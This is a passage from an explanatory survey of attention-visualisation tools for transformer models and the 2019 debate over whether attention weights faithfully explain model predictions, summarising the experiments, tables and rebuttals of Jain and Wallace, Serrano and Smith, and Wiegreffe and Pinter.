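BertViz shows one text at a time, so a striking pattern may be peculiar to that text. AttentionViz addresses this by plotting queries and keys from many inputs together. For each head, it computes the query and key vectors of every token in about 200 sentences and projects them into two or three dimensions. Each token appears as two points, one for its query and one for its key. A query and a key that lie close together should have a large dot product, and therefore a large attention weight.

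This works only after two adjustments, neither of which changes the weights. Queries and keys often form separate clouds, so Yeh and colleagues shift all the keys by the same vector $v$. The new scores are

$$q \cdot (k_j + v) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot v .$$

The extra term is the same for every key in a row, so it cancels in the softmax. They also multiply the queries by a constant and divide the keys by it, which leaves every dot product unchanged. After these steps, distance tracked the dot product closely in BERT, with an average rank correlation of −0.94 (−1 means that a smaller distance always went with a larger dot product). The correlation for GPT-2 was −0.79, so its plots are less reliable.

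In these plots, heads that attend to the next token often form spirals because the points follow the order of the sentence. In heads whose queries and keys overlap heavily, tokens mostly attend to themselves or to other copies of the same word. The method also revealed a head in an image model in which each patch attended only to itself. Yeh and colleagues checked the parameters and found that the head's query and key matrices were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. That check is more convincing than the plot because it doesn't depend on the projection.

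AttentionViz's projection distorts distances, and one of the researchers who tried the tool asked how to know whether to trust what it showed. A head compares queries and keys only within one input, so neighbouring points from different sentences never interacted. The plot shows what a head would tend to match, and users need the single-sentence view to see what it did match. Like BertViz, AttentionViz leaves out the value vectors, which Yeh and colleagues considered essential but did not know how to fit into the same picture.

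*Dodrio* (2021) condenses many inputs into an overview with one circle per head. It colors a head red if its attention follows the meaning of words and blue if it follows grammar, by a test borrowed from Clark and colleagues. Larger circles mark more important heads, but by default "importance" is the head's largest attention weight, averaged over the dataset. A head that always put nearly all its weight on one uninformative token would get a large circle unless the calculation excluded that token. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, every circle was the same size because every head had a score close to 1. Dodrio can use gradients instead, which are closer to what most people mean by importance.

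### Viewers that show more than attention

*VL-InterpreT* (2022) is for models that process images and text together. It displays the attention within the image, within the text and between the two, as well as the hidden vectors in each layer. It can run a model live, so a user who suspects that the model relies on a certain word can delete that word and see how the weights and vectors change. *LVLM-Interpret* (2024), a tool for larger models of this kind, lets users compare raw attention with relevancy maps and a causal analysis.

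Attention plays a smaller part in *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025), which translates the vector at each position and layer into the vocabulary token it most resembles and displays these tokens in a grid. The colours show how probable each token is, so this heatmap contains no attention weights. A second diagram shows streams flowing up through the layers into the prediction. It uses attention weights averaged over heads, but the width of each stream depends on the size of the vectors that the attention part and the feed-forward network add. An attention layer that adds very little therefore gets a thin stream, however concentrated its weights are.

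They tried it on an error by Mistral 7B, a language model with 32 layers. Asked to reverse the digits 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. The grid for the attention outputs showed little of use. The grid for the feed-forward networks had an 8, the correct digit, in the fourth-last layer, but the 3 persisted to the end. When the researchers inserted an 8 into the vector at that position, the model wrote the two digits in the right order but then added an extra 3. This is only one example, and the intervention was crude. Still, the most useful clue came from the feed-forward networks, which have no attention weights, so neither BertViz nor exBERT would have displayed it.

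### Large models, long texts and fast attention

These tools date from when models were small and the sentences people gave them were short. In BertViz's model view, a language model with 80 layers of 64 heads would need 5,120 thumbnails, too many to browse. The documentation says BertViz is meant for shorter inputs and suggests loading only some layers if it becomes slow. Brunello and colleagues drew only the top five of Mistral's 32 layers in their example, because the full diagram would have been very tall.

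The length of the text is the harder problem, because the number of weights grows with the square of the length. For a text of 100,000 tokens, each head's matrix has 10 billion cells and takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per cell. In a heatmap 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 pixels tall, every pixel would have to represent 10,000 weights. A viewer could display their average or their maximum, but the two pictures might look quite different, because averaging would hide a single large weight that the maximum would show.

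Current software usually avoids creating this matrix at all. The output of a head can be written as

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} ,$$

and a program can build up the two sums separately. It goes through the keys and values in blocks, adds each block to both running totals and divides at the end. It never has to store the individual attention weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several such methods, including versions of FlashAttention, which work on small blocks in the processor's fast on-chip memory. They compute the same output with much less memory, but they leave a viewer nothing to draw.

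According to Hugging Face's documentation, attention functions in its library's current interface may return their weights but don't have to. Drawing a heatmap may therefore require loading the model with the slower "eager" method, which computes the full matrix. Even with this method, version 5 of the library stopped returning the weights for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, until the patch *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* restored them in early 2026.

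For long texts, it is more practical to save the queries and keys and recompute only the rows of interest, since one row for 100,000 tokens is only 100,000 numbers. But the researcher then has to know in advance which head and position to look at, rather than finding them by browsing. None of these methods works for a model available only through a company's online service, since such services generally don't give out attention weights, queries or keys.

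## What was the evidence in 2019 that attention is not explanation?

It takes an experiment, not just a display of the attention weights, to find out whether a prediction depended on them. In early 2019, Jain and Wallace ran several such experiments, mainly on BiLSTMs with a single attention layer. Serrano and Smith independently ran different experiments on similar models at about the same time. Jain and Wallace concluded that people should not treat standard attention layers as giving meaningful explanations. Serrano and Smith reached a milder conclusion, that attention weights are noisy predictors of importance.

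### Models, tasks and two requirements

Jain and Wallace began with two properties they would expect of attention weights that faithfully explained predictions. First, the weights should correlate with other measures of each word's importance. Second, different weights should lead to a different prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the substituted weights explain it as plausibly as the original ones, and a heatmap of either would be an arbitrary explanation.

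They tested these properties on three kinds of task. Seven of the tasks were classification with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet mentions a bad reaction to a drug, or whether a hospital discharge summary carries the code for diabetes. In question answering, the models answered questions about CNN news articles and short artificial stories. In natural language inference, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average text length ranged from 8 words in the simplest stories to 2,188 in one set of discharge summaries.

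The models differed in the encoder, which turns words into the vectors that attention combines. For comparison with the BiLSTM, Jain and Wallace trained an "averaging" model, which processes each word separately, so a word's vector contains nothing about its neighbours. They also tried convolutional encoders, which add information only from nearby words.

### Do attention weights agree with other measures?

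For the correlation test, Jain and Wallace measured each word's importance in two ways. One was the gradient, the output's sensitivity to that word. The other was leave-one-out: they deleted the word, ran the model again and recorded how far the output moved. They measured that movement by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the classes:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat y_{1i} - \hat y_{2i}| .$$

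With two classes, this distance is the change in the probability of either one. If the probability that a review is positive goes from 0.01 to 0.03, the distance is 0.02.

"Attention is not Explanation" computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, to measure how much a word matters given the attention shown in the heatmap. A word can also matter by drawing attention away from other words, which these gradients miss. Leave-one-out includes this effect because the model recomputes its attention weights after each word is removed, and it gave similar results.

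To compare two rankings of the same words, they used Kendall's tau. It considers every pair of words and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and those they put in opposite orders ($D$). For $n$ words without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} .$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated ones about 0. A tau of 0.4 means 70% of the pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The table gives the mean tau between attention weights and each measure. Ranges cover the different predicted classes or, for the artificial stories, three versions of the task.

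| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Drug reactions in tweets | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
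| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Chronic or acute anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions on artificial stories | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Natural language inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

For BiLSTMs, the mean correlations between attention and gradients range from 0.08 to 0.47, which means that the two put 54% to 74% of word pairs in the same order. For the averaging models, they range from 0.48 to 0.84, or 74% to 92% of pairs. The same kind of attention layer therefore agreed much better with gradients when the encoder did not mix information between words.

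Kendall's tau gives every pair of words the same importance, which is a weakness here. The discharge summaries in the diabetes task average 1,858 words, which makes about 1.7 million pairs, and only about 1% of those involve any of the ten most heavily weighted words. Attention and gradients could agree on all ten and still have a low tau if they ordered the irrelevant words differently. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but replied that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. In BiLSTMs, that correlation was generally higher than either measure's correlation with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they conceded that attention might still agree strongly with the other measures on the top few words.

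*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) questioned whether agreement with other importance measures is a good test of attention. It compared several newer measures with one another and with attention. In a BiLSTM, the importance measures had an average tau of 0.43 with one another but only 0.18 with attention, which fits the 2019 finding. In DistilBERT, a small transformer, they averaged 0.11 with one another and 0.17 with attention (combined across layers by a method called attention rollout). Anyone who rejected attention for disagreeing with the other measures would therefore have to reject nearly all of those measures too. Neely and colleagues concluded that without a known correct ranking, correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. The low correlations of 2019 are a reason for suspicion, but they can't by themselves establish that attention is the measure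 at fault.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In their other tests, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed, replaced its attention weights and measured how the output changed. These tests don't depend on another measure of importance. In the permutation test, they randomly reassigned the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. For many inputs, shuffling the weights barely changed the prediction, even though one word had a large weight and would have stood out on a heatmap.

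The model gave the film review containing "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the attention weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The correlation between attention and gradients was also low for this review, with a tau of 0.29.

In the second test, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial attention weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the model's own that still give nearly the same output. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

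$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{2},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_t p_t \ln(p_t / m_t)$. The divergence is 0 for identical weights. If two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and swap them, it is 0.37. It reaches its maximum of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when all the weight moves to words that previously had none.

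The search looked for several adversarial sets $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ at once, all far from the original weights $\hat\alpha$ and from each other:

$$\max \; \sum_{i} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha^{(i)}), \hat y(\hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon \; \text{ for every } i .$$

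The permitted change in the output, $\epsilon$, was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers. An optimizer adjusted the weights step by step, with a heavy penalty for exceeding $\epsilon$. For each input, Jain and Wallace recorded the largest divergence among the sets of weights that stayed within this limit.

For many inputs, that divergence was close to the maximum. For the film review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output was still 0.01. On a heatmap of the new weights, "was" would appear to have made the review negative, but "waste" and "was" can't both be mainly responsible. Inputs with one dominant word were slightly harder to manipulate this way, but the search still succeeded on many of them in every dataset.

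The limit of 0.01 is less strict for very confident predictions, like the one for the film review. The model computes a score and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Near 0 or 1, the score can change considerably while the probability barely moves. Moving the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 takes a change of 0.70 in the score, but moving it from 0.50 to 0.51 takes only 0.04. The adversarial weights can therefore change the score more for a confident prediction without exceeding the limit.

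In another example, from the artificial stories, the model read that John travelled to the garden and Sandra travelled to the garden, and had to say where Sandra was. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) explains that the original weights emphasised the garden in Sandra's sentence, while the adversarial weights emphasised the one in John's. The output changed by only 0.003. Both positions contain the right answer, so it is not surprising that emphasising either gives nearly the same output, even though the second heatmap looks like a mistake in reasoning. This case is good evidence that the output doesn't determine the heatmap, and weaker evidence that the original heatmap was misleading.

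### The diabetes exception and a test on clinical notes

Attention behaved as one would hope in one group of cases, the discharge summaries that the model classified as showing diabetes. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions considerably, and the adversarial search found only weights fairly close to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops if the model doesn't attend to them. The search easily found very different weights for summaries classified as negative, which contain no such words.

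The correlation test would not have revealed this exception. The mean tau between the attention weights and gradients was 0.38 for the positive diabetes cases and 0.47 for the negative ones, so agreement was lower where the weights mattered more. This supports the worry that tau reflects the ordering of many unimportant words.

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the tests on longer medical records, for tasks such as predicting whether a patient would die within a year. The results were similar. Tau was 0.24 to 0.49 for recurrent encoders and 0.55 to 0.89 for averaging ones, and substituting different attention weights left predictions mostly unchanged.

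They also replaced the learned weights with ones from a much simpler model, a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed score for how strongly it points to an outcome. They converted the sizes of these scores into attention weights. The table shows how well each version separated patients with and without the outcome, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | No attention | Learned attention | Replaced after training | Replaced before training |
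|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Complications of knee surgery | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Complications of hip surgery | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Types of illness | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Attention was useful in these models, since removing it lowered performance by 8 to 13 points. But the particular weights the model learned were often not essential, because the replacements differed considerably from them and usually worked about as well. Jain and colleagues took this as further evidence that attention weights are hard to interpret. It also suggests that the layer can improve a model by emphasising relevant words, even though there is no single correct way to distribute that emphasis.

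### Why different weights can give the same output

The classifier's equation explains much of this. With two classes, it amounts to

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t z_t\Big), \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t ,$$

so each hidden state has its own score $z_t$, and attention only determines how the model averages these scores. If the scores are all similar, every choice of weights gives a similar result.

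In the phrase "what a waste of time", a recurrent encoder can make the words' hidden states similar by spreading information about "waste" to the surrounding words. The table uses invented scores for this phrase. In both models, the original weights are 0.70 on "waste", 0.15 on "time" and 0.05 on each of the other words. The altered weights swap the values for "waste" and "what".

| | what | a | waste | of | time | Output, original weights | Output, altered weights |
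|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without mixing | 0 | 0 | −8.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.003 | 0.366 |
| Scores after mixing | −4.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 | −4.7 | −4.6 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Without mixing, only "waste" makes the review strongly negative, so moving the weight away from it changes the output a lot. After mixing, the hidden state at "what" is nearly as negative as the one at "waste". The word "waste" may still be the reason for the prediction in both models, but in the model with mixing its influence no longer depends on the weight at its own position.

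Alternative weights can exist even without the mixing that Jain and Wallace suspected was the cause. A text of $T$ words has $T$ weights, which must sum to 1, and fixing the output adds one more constraint. Unless the average score is at the top or bottom of its range, a text of three or more words has infinitely many sets of weights that give the same output. How far these weights can be from the originals is therefore more informative than whether they exist. In the positive diabetes cases, probably only a few hidden states have high scores, so the search can't move much weight away from them without lowering the prediction.

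### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith used an easier test, which required only that the weights rank the attention layer's own inputs, the hidden states, by their importance to the output. They describe this as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. A heatmap over a text suggests that the highlighted words were important to the whole model, but passing this test wouldn't show which words mattered, because it leaves out everything the encoder did before the attention layer. For the same reason, the gap between words and hidden states can't explain a failure.

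They trained classifiers on questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted into ten topics, and on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, sorted by rating. Half of the models applied attention to all the words at once. The others were hierarchical attention networks like Yang and colleagues', and for these they tested only the weights on sentences. To remove a word or sentence, they set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and ran the final classification layer again. Without rescaling, the combined vector would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training.

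Removing one item at a time gave fairly encouraging results. The item with the largest weight usually affected the output more than a randomly chosen one, and when it didn't, the two weights were often nearly equal. But in the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, removing either item left the decision unchanged in 84% to 90% of cases, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggested that several sentences may each be enough for the decision. If so, the highlighted sentence could be a real reason for the decision even though removing it alone wouldn't change the outcome.

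They therefore removed items one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals, because it should put the items that the decision depends on near the top. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but finding that set would mean trying every subset. They instead compared attention with three other rankings: random order, order by gradient, and order by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight. The gradient measures how the probability of the chosen class responds to each attention weight. If another ranking regularly needs fewer removals, attention can't be identifying the smallest set.

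Ranking by attention often worked better than ranking at random, but it often worked worse than ranking by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller decision-changing set than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking found the smaller set for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often gave slightly better results than the gradient alone.

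The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because it distinguishes items that support the decision from items that oppose it. Attention weights are always positive, so they can't show this difference. If a model gives a large weight to a sentence that counts against its decision, removing that sentence strengthens the decision, and the attention ranking has used up a removal without getting closer to changing it. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better if importance meant influence towards any class. Attention was better at finding a single decisive item in 14 of the 24 models, where removing its top-ranked item changed the decision more often than removing the gradient's.

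The comparison of encoders in "Is Attention Interpretable?" is the best evidence that mixing information between words matters. Among models that applied attention to all the words, those with recurrent encoders often kept their decision until a large share of the words had been removed. Models with convolutional encoders, which mixed in only the two neighbours on each side, changed their decisions much sooner. Models without an encoder changed theirs sooner still, and in these models attention ranked the words' importance about as well as the gradient did, or better. Leaving out the encoder made the weights easier to interpret but lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points compared with using a recurrent one.

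Newer work suggests caution about relying on any single removal method. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models by keeping the 20% of tokens that attention ranked highest and either deleting the rest or replacing them with words from other texts. They then measured how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For Llama 3.2 on an inference task, the kept tokens did better 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than chance. With deletion, attention beat the gradient in all seven models on short film reviews, although in three of them it won no more than about 53% of comparisons with random sets. These tests concern input tokens, not hidden states, so they don't overturn the 2019 result, but they show that gradient rankings are not always better than attention rankings.

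### The argument in steps

Jain and Wallace's case can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. If attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they rank words much as other importance measures do.
2. In BiLSTMs, the two rankings agree only weakly.
3. If attention weights explain predictions faithfully, very different weights lead to different predictions.
4. In BiLSTMs, very different weights often lead to nearly the same prediction.
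5. Therefore, attention weights in BiLSTMs are not, in general, faithful explanations of predictions.

Premises 1 and 2 support the conclusion on their own, and so do 3 and 4, so a full reply has to address both pairs. Serrano and Smith give a third argument for a similar conclusion. If a larger weight meant that a hidden state mattered more, removing hidden states in order of weight should change the decision about as quickly as removing them in any other order, but often it doesn't.

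The experiments support premises 2 and 4 well for the models tested, but their scope is narrow. Jain and Wallace did not test translation or other tasks that produce whole texts, and neither pair tested attention with many heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* also notes that this debate has mostly concerned encoder models used for classification.

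The assumptions about what a faithful explanation must do are easier to dispute. Jain and Wallace did not regard gradients or leave-one-out as the true measure of importance, and they admitted that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. Jacovi and Goldberg trace premise 3 to a more general assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A review with two damning phrases is a possible counterexample, since a model could reach the same output by relying on either. Jain and Wallace recognised this possibility and thought a heatmap should then highlight both phrases, but they accepted that others might be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

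Jain and Wallace conceded that the adversarial weights might be very unlikely under the model's own attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this central to their reply, objecting that searching for weights separately for each input doesn't show that any trained model would produce them.

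## How did "Attention is not not Explanation" answer?

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation experiments, which showed that attention weights in BiLSTMs agree only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. But they objected to the argument based on substituting other weights, and designed four tests to replace it.

The exchange began on blogs. Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their arguments in a post that also criticised the rank correlations. Sarthak Jain answered with another post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper to deal with some of the criticisms. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) later went over both posts in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*

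### Two objections to swapping the weights

The first objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The attention layer computes them from the hidden states, and training adjusts that layer together with the encoder and the output layer, so each comes to depend on the others. People trust attention because the model learned where to attend, but Jain and Wallace replaced the computed weights with ones that the trained attention layer did not produce.

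Jain agreed that the attention layer is the proper thing to study, not the single heatmap, but asked why papers then print heatmaps for a handful of examples. That is a fair question about how people use heatmaps, but it doesn't justify the adversarial weights, because the original heatmap at least came from an intact model. Bibal and colleagues cite a harsher critique by Ju and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that the manipulation is meaningless because a model with altered weights is not a trained model. This goes too far, since changing one part of a system and watching the result is an ordinary way to learn what the part does. Here it shows how much the output layer depends on the attention weights, given these hidden states.

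The second objection is that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. An average film review has 179 weights to adjust, so Wiegreffe and Pinter found it unsurprising that a search for alternative weights succeeds. They pointed out that shuffling the weights had a much larger effect in the CNN question-answering task, where the model chooses among many answers.

Jain accepted that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. A faithful explanation requires an answer, and the four tests address that question only indirectly.

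### Does the model need its attention weights?

In their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter set out three requirements that attention weights should meet to explain predictions faithfully. The model should need the weights to perform well. It should be hard to get similar predictions from very different weights. And the weights should still be useful without the context that the encoder adds.

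For the first requirement, "Attention is not not Explanation" rebuilt the BiLSTM for six of the original two-class tasks and trained a second version that gave every word the same weight. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive texts that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights | Difference |
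|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Chronic or acute anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 News) | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter summed up the weakest cases as "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped the two news tasks and kept the film review task as a borderline case, though by these scores alone it hardly differs from the hockey and baseball task. Dropping the hockey and baseball task also removes the lowest correlations in the original paper, but the correlations for the remaining tasks are still modest.

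The test is useful for choosing tasks, but it doesn't show whether the original network relies on the attention weights it learned. The equal-weights model is trained separately, so its success shows only that a network can do the task without them. The result also doesn't help someone looking at a heatmap from a news classifier, because the heatmap looks just as definite whether or not the model needs attention.

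### How much do the weights vary between training runs?

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can end with different attention weights. To measure this normal variation, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds and compared their attention weights with the original model's. The weights stayed surprisingly similar for the film review sentences. They varied widely for discharge summaries without the diabetes code, so the large divergences that the adversarial search found there are less impressive.

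But this variation is also a problem for people who use heatmaps. If training with a new random seed changes the heatmap but not the prediction, the heatmap partly reflects the model's random starting weights. A defender of attention can answer that the two models reached the same prediction in different ways, so each heatmap may be faithful to its own model.

Choosing between these readings requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that is true, different heatmaps for models with matching predictions are evidence against attention as an explanation. But the assumption is as doubtful as the similar one behind the original tests, since different reasoning can lead to the same answer. The diabetes result may also have a simpler cause, which is that a summary with no sign of diabetes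 contains no particular word for the model to attend to.

### Training an adversary as one consistent model

The most direct answer to the original experiment was to train a complete adversarial model. It learns a single set of parameters for all texts, so it can't choose convenient weights for each one. For each text, training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

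where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the original model. The first term is small when their predictions are close. The second lowers the loss when their attention weights differ. The number $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between the two. At zero, the adversary only has to copy the predictions, and as $\lambda$ rises, it gains more by moving its weights away, even if it copies less accurately.

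Each value of $\lambda$ gives one point on a curve, with the divergence between the attention weights (JSD, at most 0.69) on the horizontal axis and the change in predictions (TVD) on the vertical axis. If the curve stays low and rises only towards the right, which Wiegreffe and Pinter call convex, the weights can change a lot with little effect on the predictions. This supports "attention is not explanation". If the curve climbs steeply from the start, which they call concave, even modest changes to the weights alter the predictions. This supports the use of attention as explanation.

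The table gives some of the points for two tasks, averaged over the test texts.

| $\lambda$ | Diabetes: JSD | TVD | F1 | Film reviews: JSD | TVD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.906 |
| 0.0005 | 0.494 | 0.029 | 0.759 | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.905 |
| 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
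| 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |

For the film reviews, the adversary's weights moved most of the way to the maximum divergence while its F1 score stayed at 0.905. This result, from a properly trained model, is good evidence for the original claim. On the Diabetes task, the weights could move a fair distance without lowering the score, but moving further lowered it considerably. Most of the curves were convex, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that this supports the view that attention weights are easy to manipulate.

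"Attention is not not Explanation" also showed that the original search had exaggerated the effect. Searching separately for each text made the attention weights diverge much more, for the same change in predictions, than any adversary applied consistently to all the texts could. For a review that praised "brilliant and moving performances" by two actors, the original search moved all of the attention to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several words, each with a weight above 0.1. All the versions gave the review a probability above 0.998 of being positive.

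One result that supports attention as an explanation is hard to see in the averages. For summaries with the diabetes code, the curve was nearly concave, which matches the exception that Jain and Wallace had found. Only about 20% of the test summaries have the code, so an average change of 0.067 could mean a change of about 0.34 in each of those and none in the rest.

A steep curve may not support faithfulness either. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe offered a second, less favourable reading of such a curve, in which the differences in prediction are small in absolute terms and the variation between random seeds is large.

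### Neither experiment isolates the original explanation

The trained adversary shows that a real model can combine these predictions with these weights, but its encoder is also new. Its hidden states may carry different information from the original model's, so each model's weights could be faithful to that model. The adversary therefore refutes the original heatmap only if the model assumption holds. Jain and Wallace's search avoided this problem by leaving the encoder unchanged, but it used weights that no trained model had produced.

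Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, analyse the dispute using a theory of causation from the philosophy of science. In this theory, a causal explanation requires a "surgical" intervention, which changes one variable while holding the other relevant ones constant. They agree with the objection that swapped weights are cut off from the rest of the model. But unlike Wiegreffe and Pinter, they conclude that attention weights alone can never causally explain a model's behaviour, because attention works only in connection with the layers before it.

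This claim seems too strong for a BiLSTM with one attention layer. A researcher can hold the hidden states constant and change only the attention weights, and any resulting change in the output is a causal effect of those weights. This experiment doesn't measure how much each word contributed to the hidden states. Grimsley and colleagues have a stronger argument when they treat attention and the earlier layers as one system, because interpreting a heatmap over words involves a claim about both.

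### Do the weights help a simpler classifier?

The remaining test checks whether the attention weights are informative outside the model that computed them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a classifier that processes each word separately, like the averaging model in the original tests, and combines the results using weights fixed in advance. They trained it with four kinds of weights. The adversary's weights came from the model with $\lambda = 0.001$. The last row of the table shows the F1 score for labelling every text positive, calculated from the share of positive texts in each test set.

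| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple classifier's own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Every text labelled positive | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In all four tasks, the simple classifier did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it also beat a full BiLSTM whose attention weights were all equal, which scored only 0.706 on Diabetes. Arbitrary weights probably could not do this.

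The simple classifier usually did poorly with the adversary's weights. The film reviews are the clearest case, because the adversary classified them as well as the original model did, but with its weights the simple classifier did barely better than calling every review positive. A likely reason is that the adversary's encoder had moved information about the telling words to other positions, where the simple classifier had only uninformative words to use. The Diabetes comparison, 0.503 against 0.753, is less clear because that adversary's own score had fallen to 0.690.

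Anaemia is the exception, with almost identical scores for the two sets of weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that most texts in this task are positive and that a few telltale words make good weights hard to replace, as in the positive diabetes cases. The adversary's weights therefore stayed closer to the original ones than in the other tasks. Equal weights scored 0.873 here, so even bad weights could lower the score only by a limited amount.

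### Is a useful guide a faithful explanation?

Wiegreffe and Pinter said that good guides satisfy "a certain sense of explainability" and contain a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model. That independence is also the test's weakness, because the test shows that the highlighted words help predict the correct label, which is a fact about the texts. A faithful explanation has to show what a particular model used, even when it used the wrong thing.

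In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, written for a general audience, they imagine an AI system that predicts rain because it believes the god of thunder is angry. That explanation would be faithful and worth knowing, since the designers could then correct the system, but it would be a terrible guide for another forecaster. Similarly, a classifier that relied on irrelevant words could have faithful attention weights and still fail the guide test.

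Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels to judge faithfulness, because a method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. They also warn against judging faithfulness by how much an explanation helps its users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help people make better decisions without reflecting the model's reasoning. Their warning concerns human users, but it applies equally to a classifier that uses the weights.

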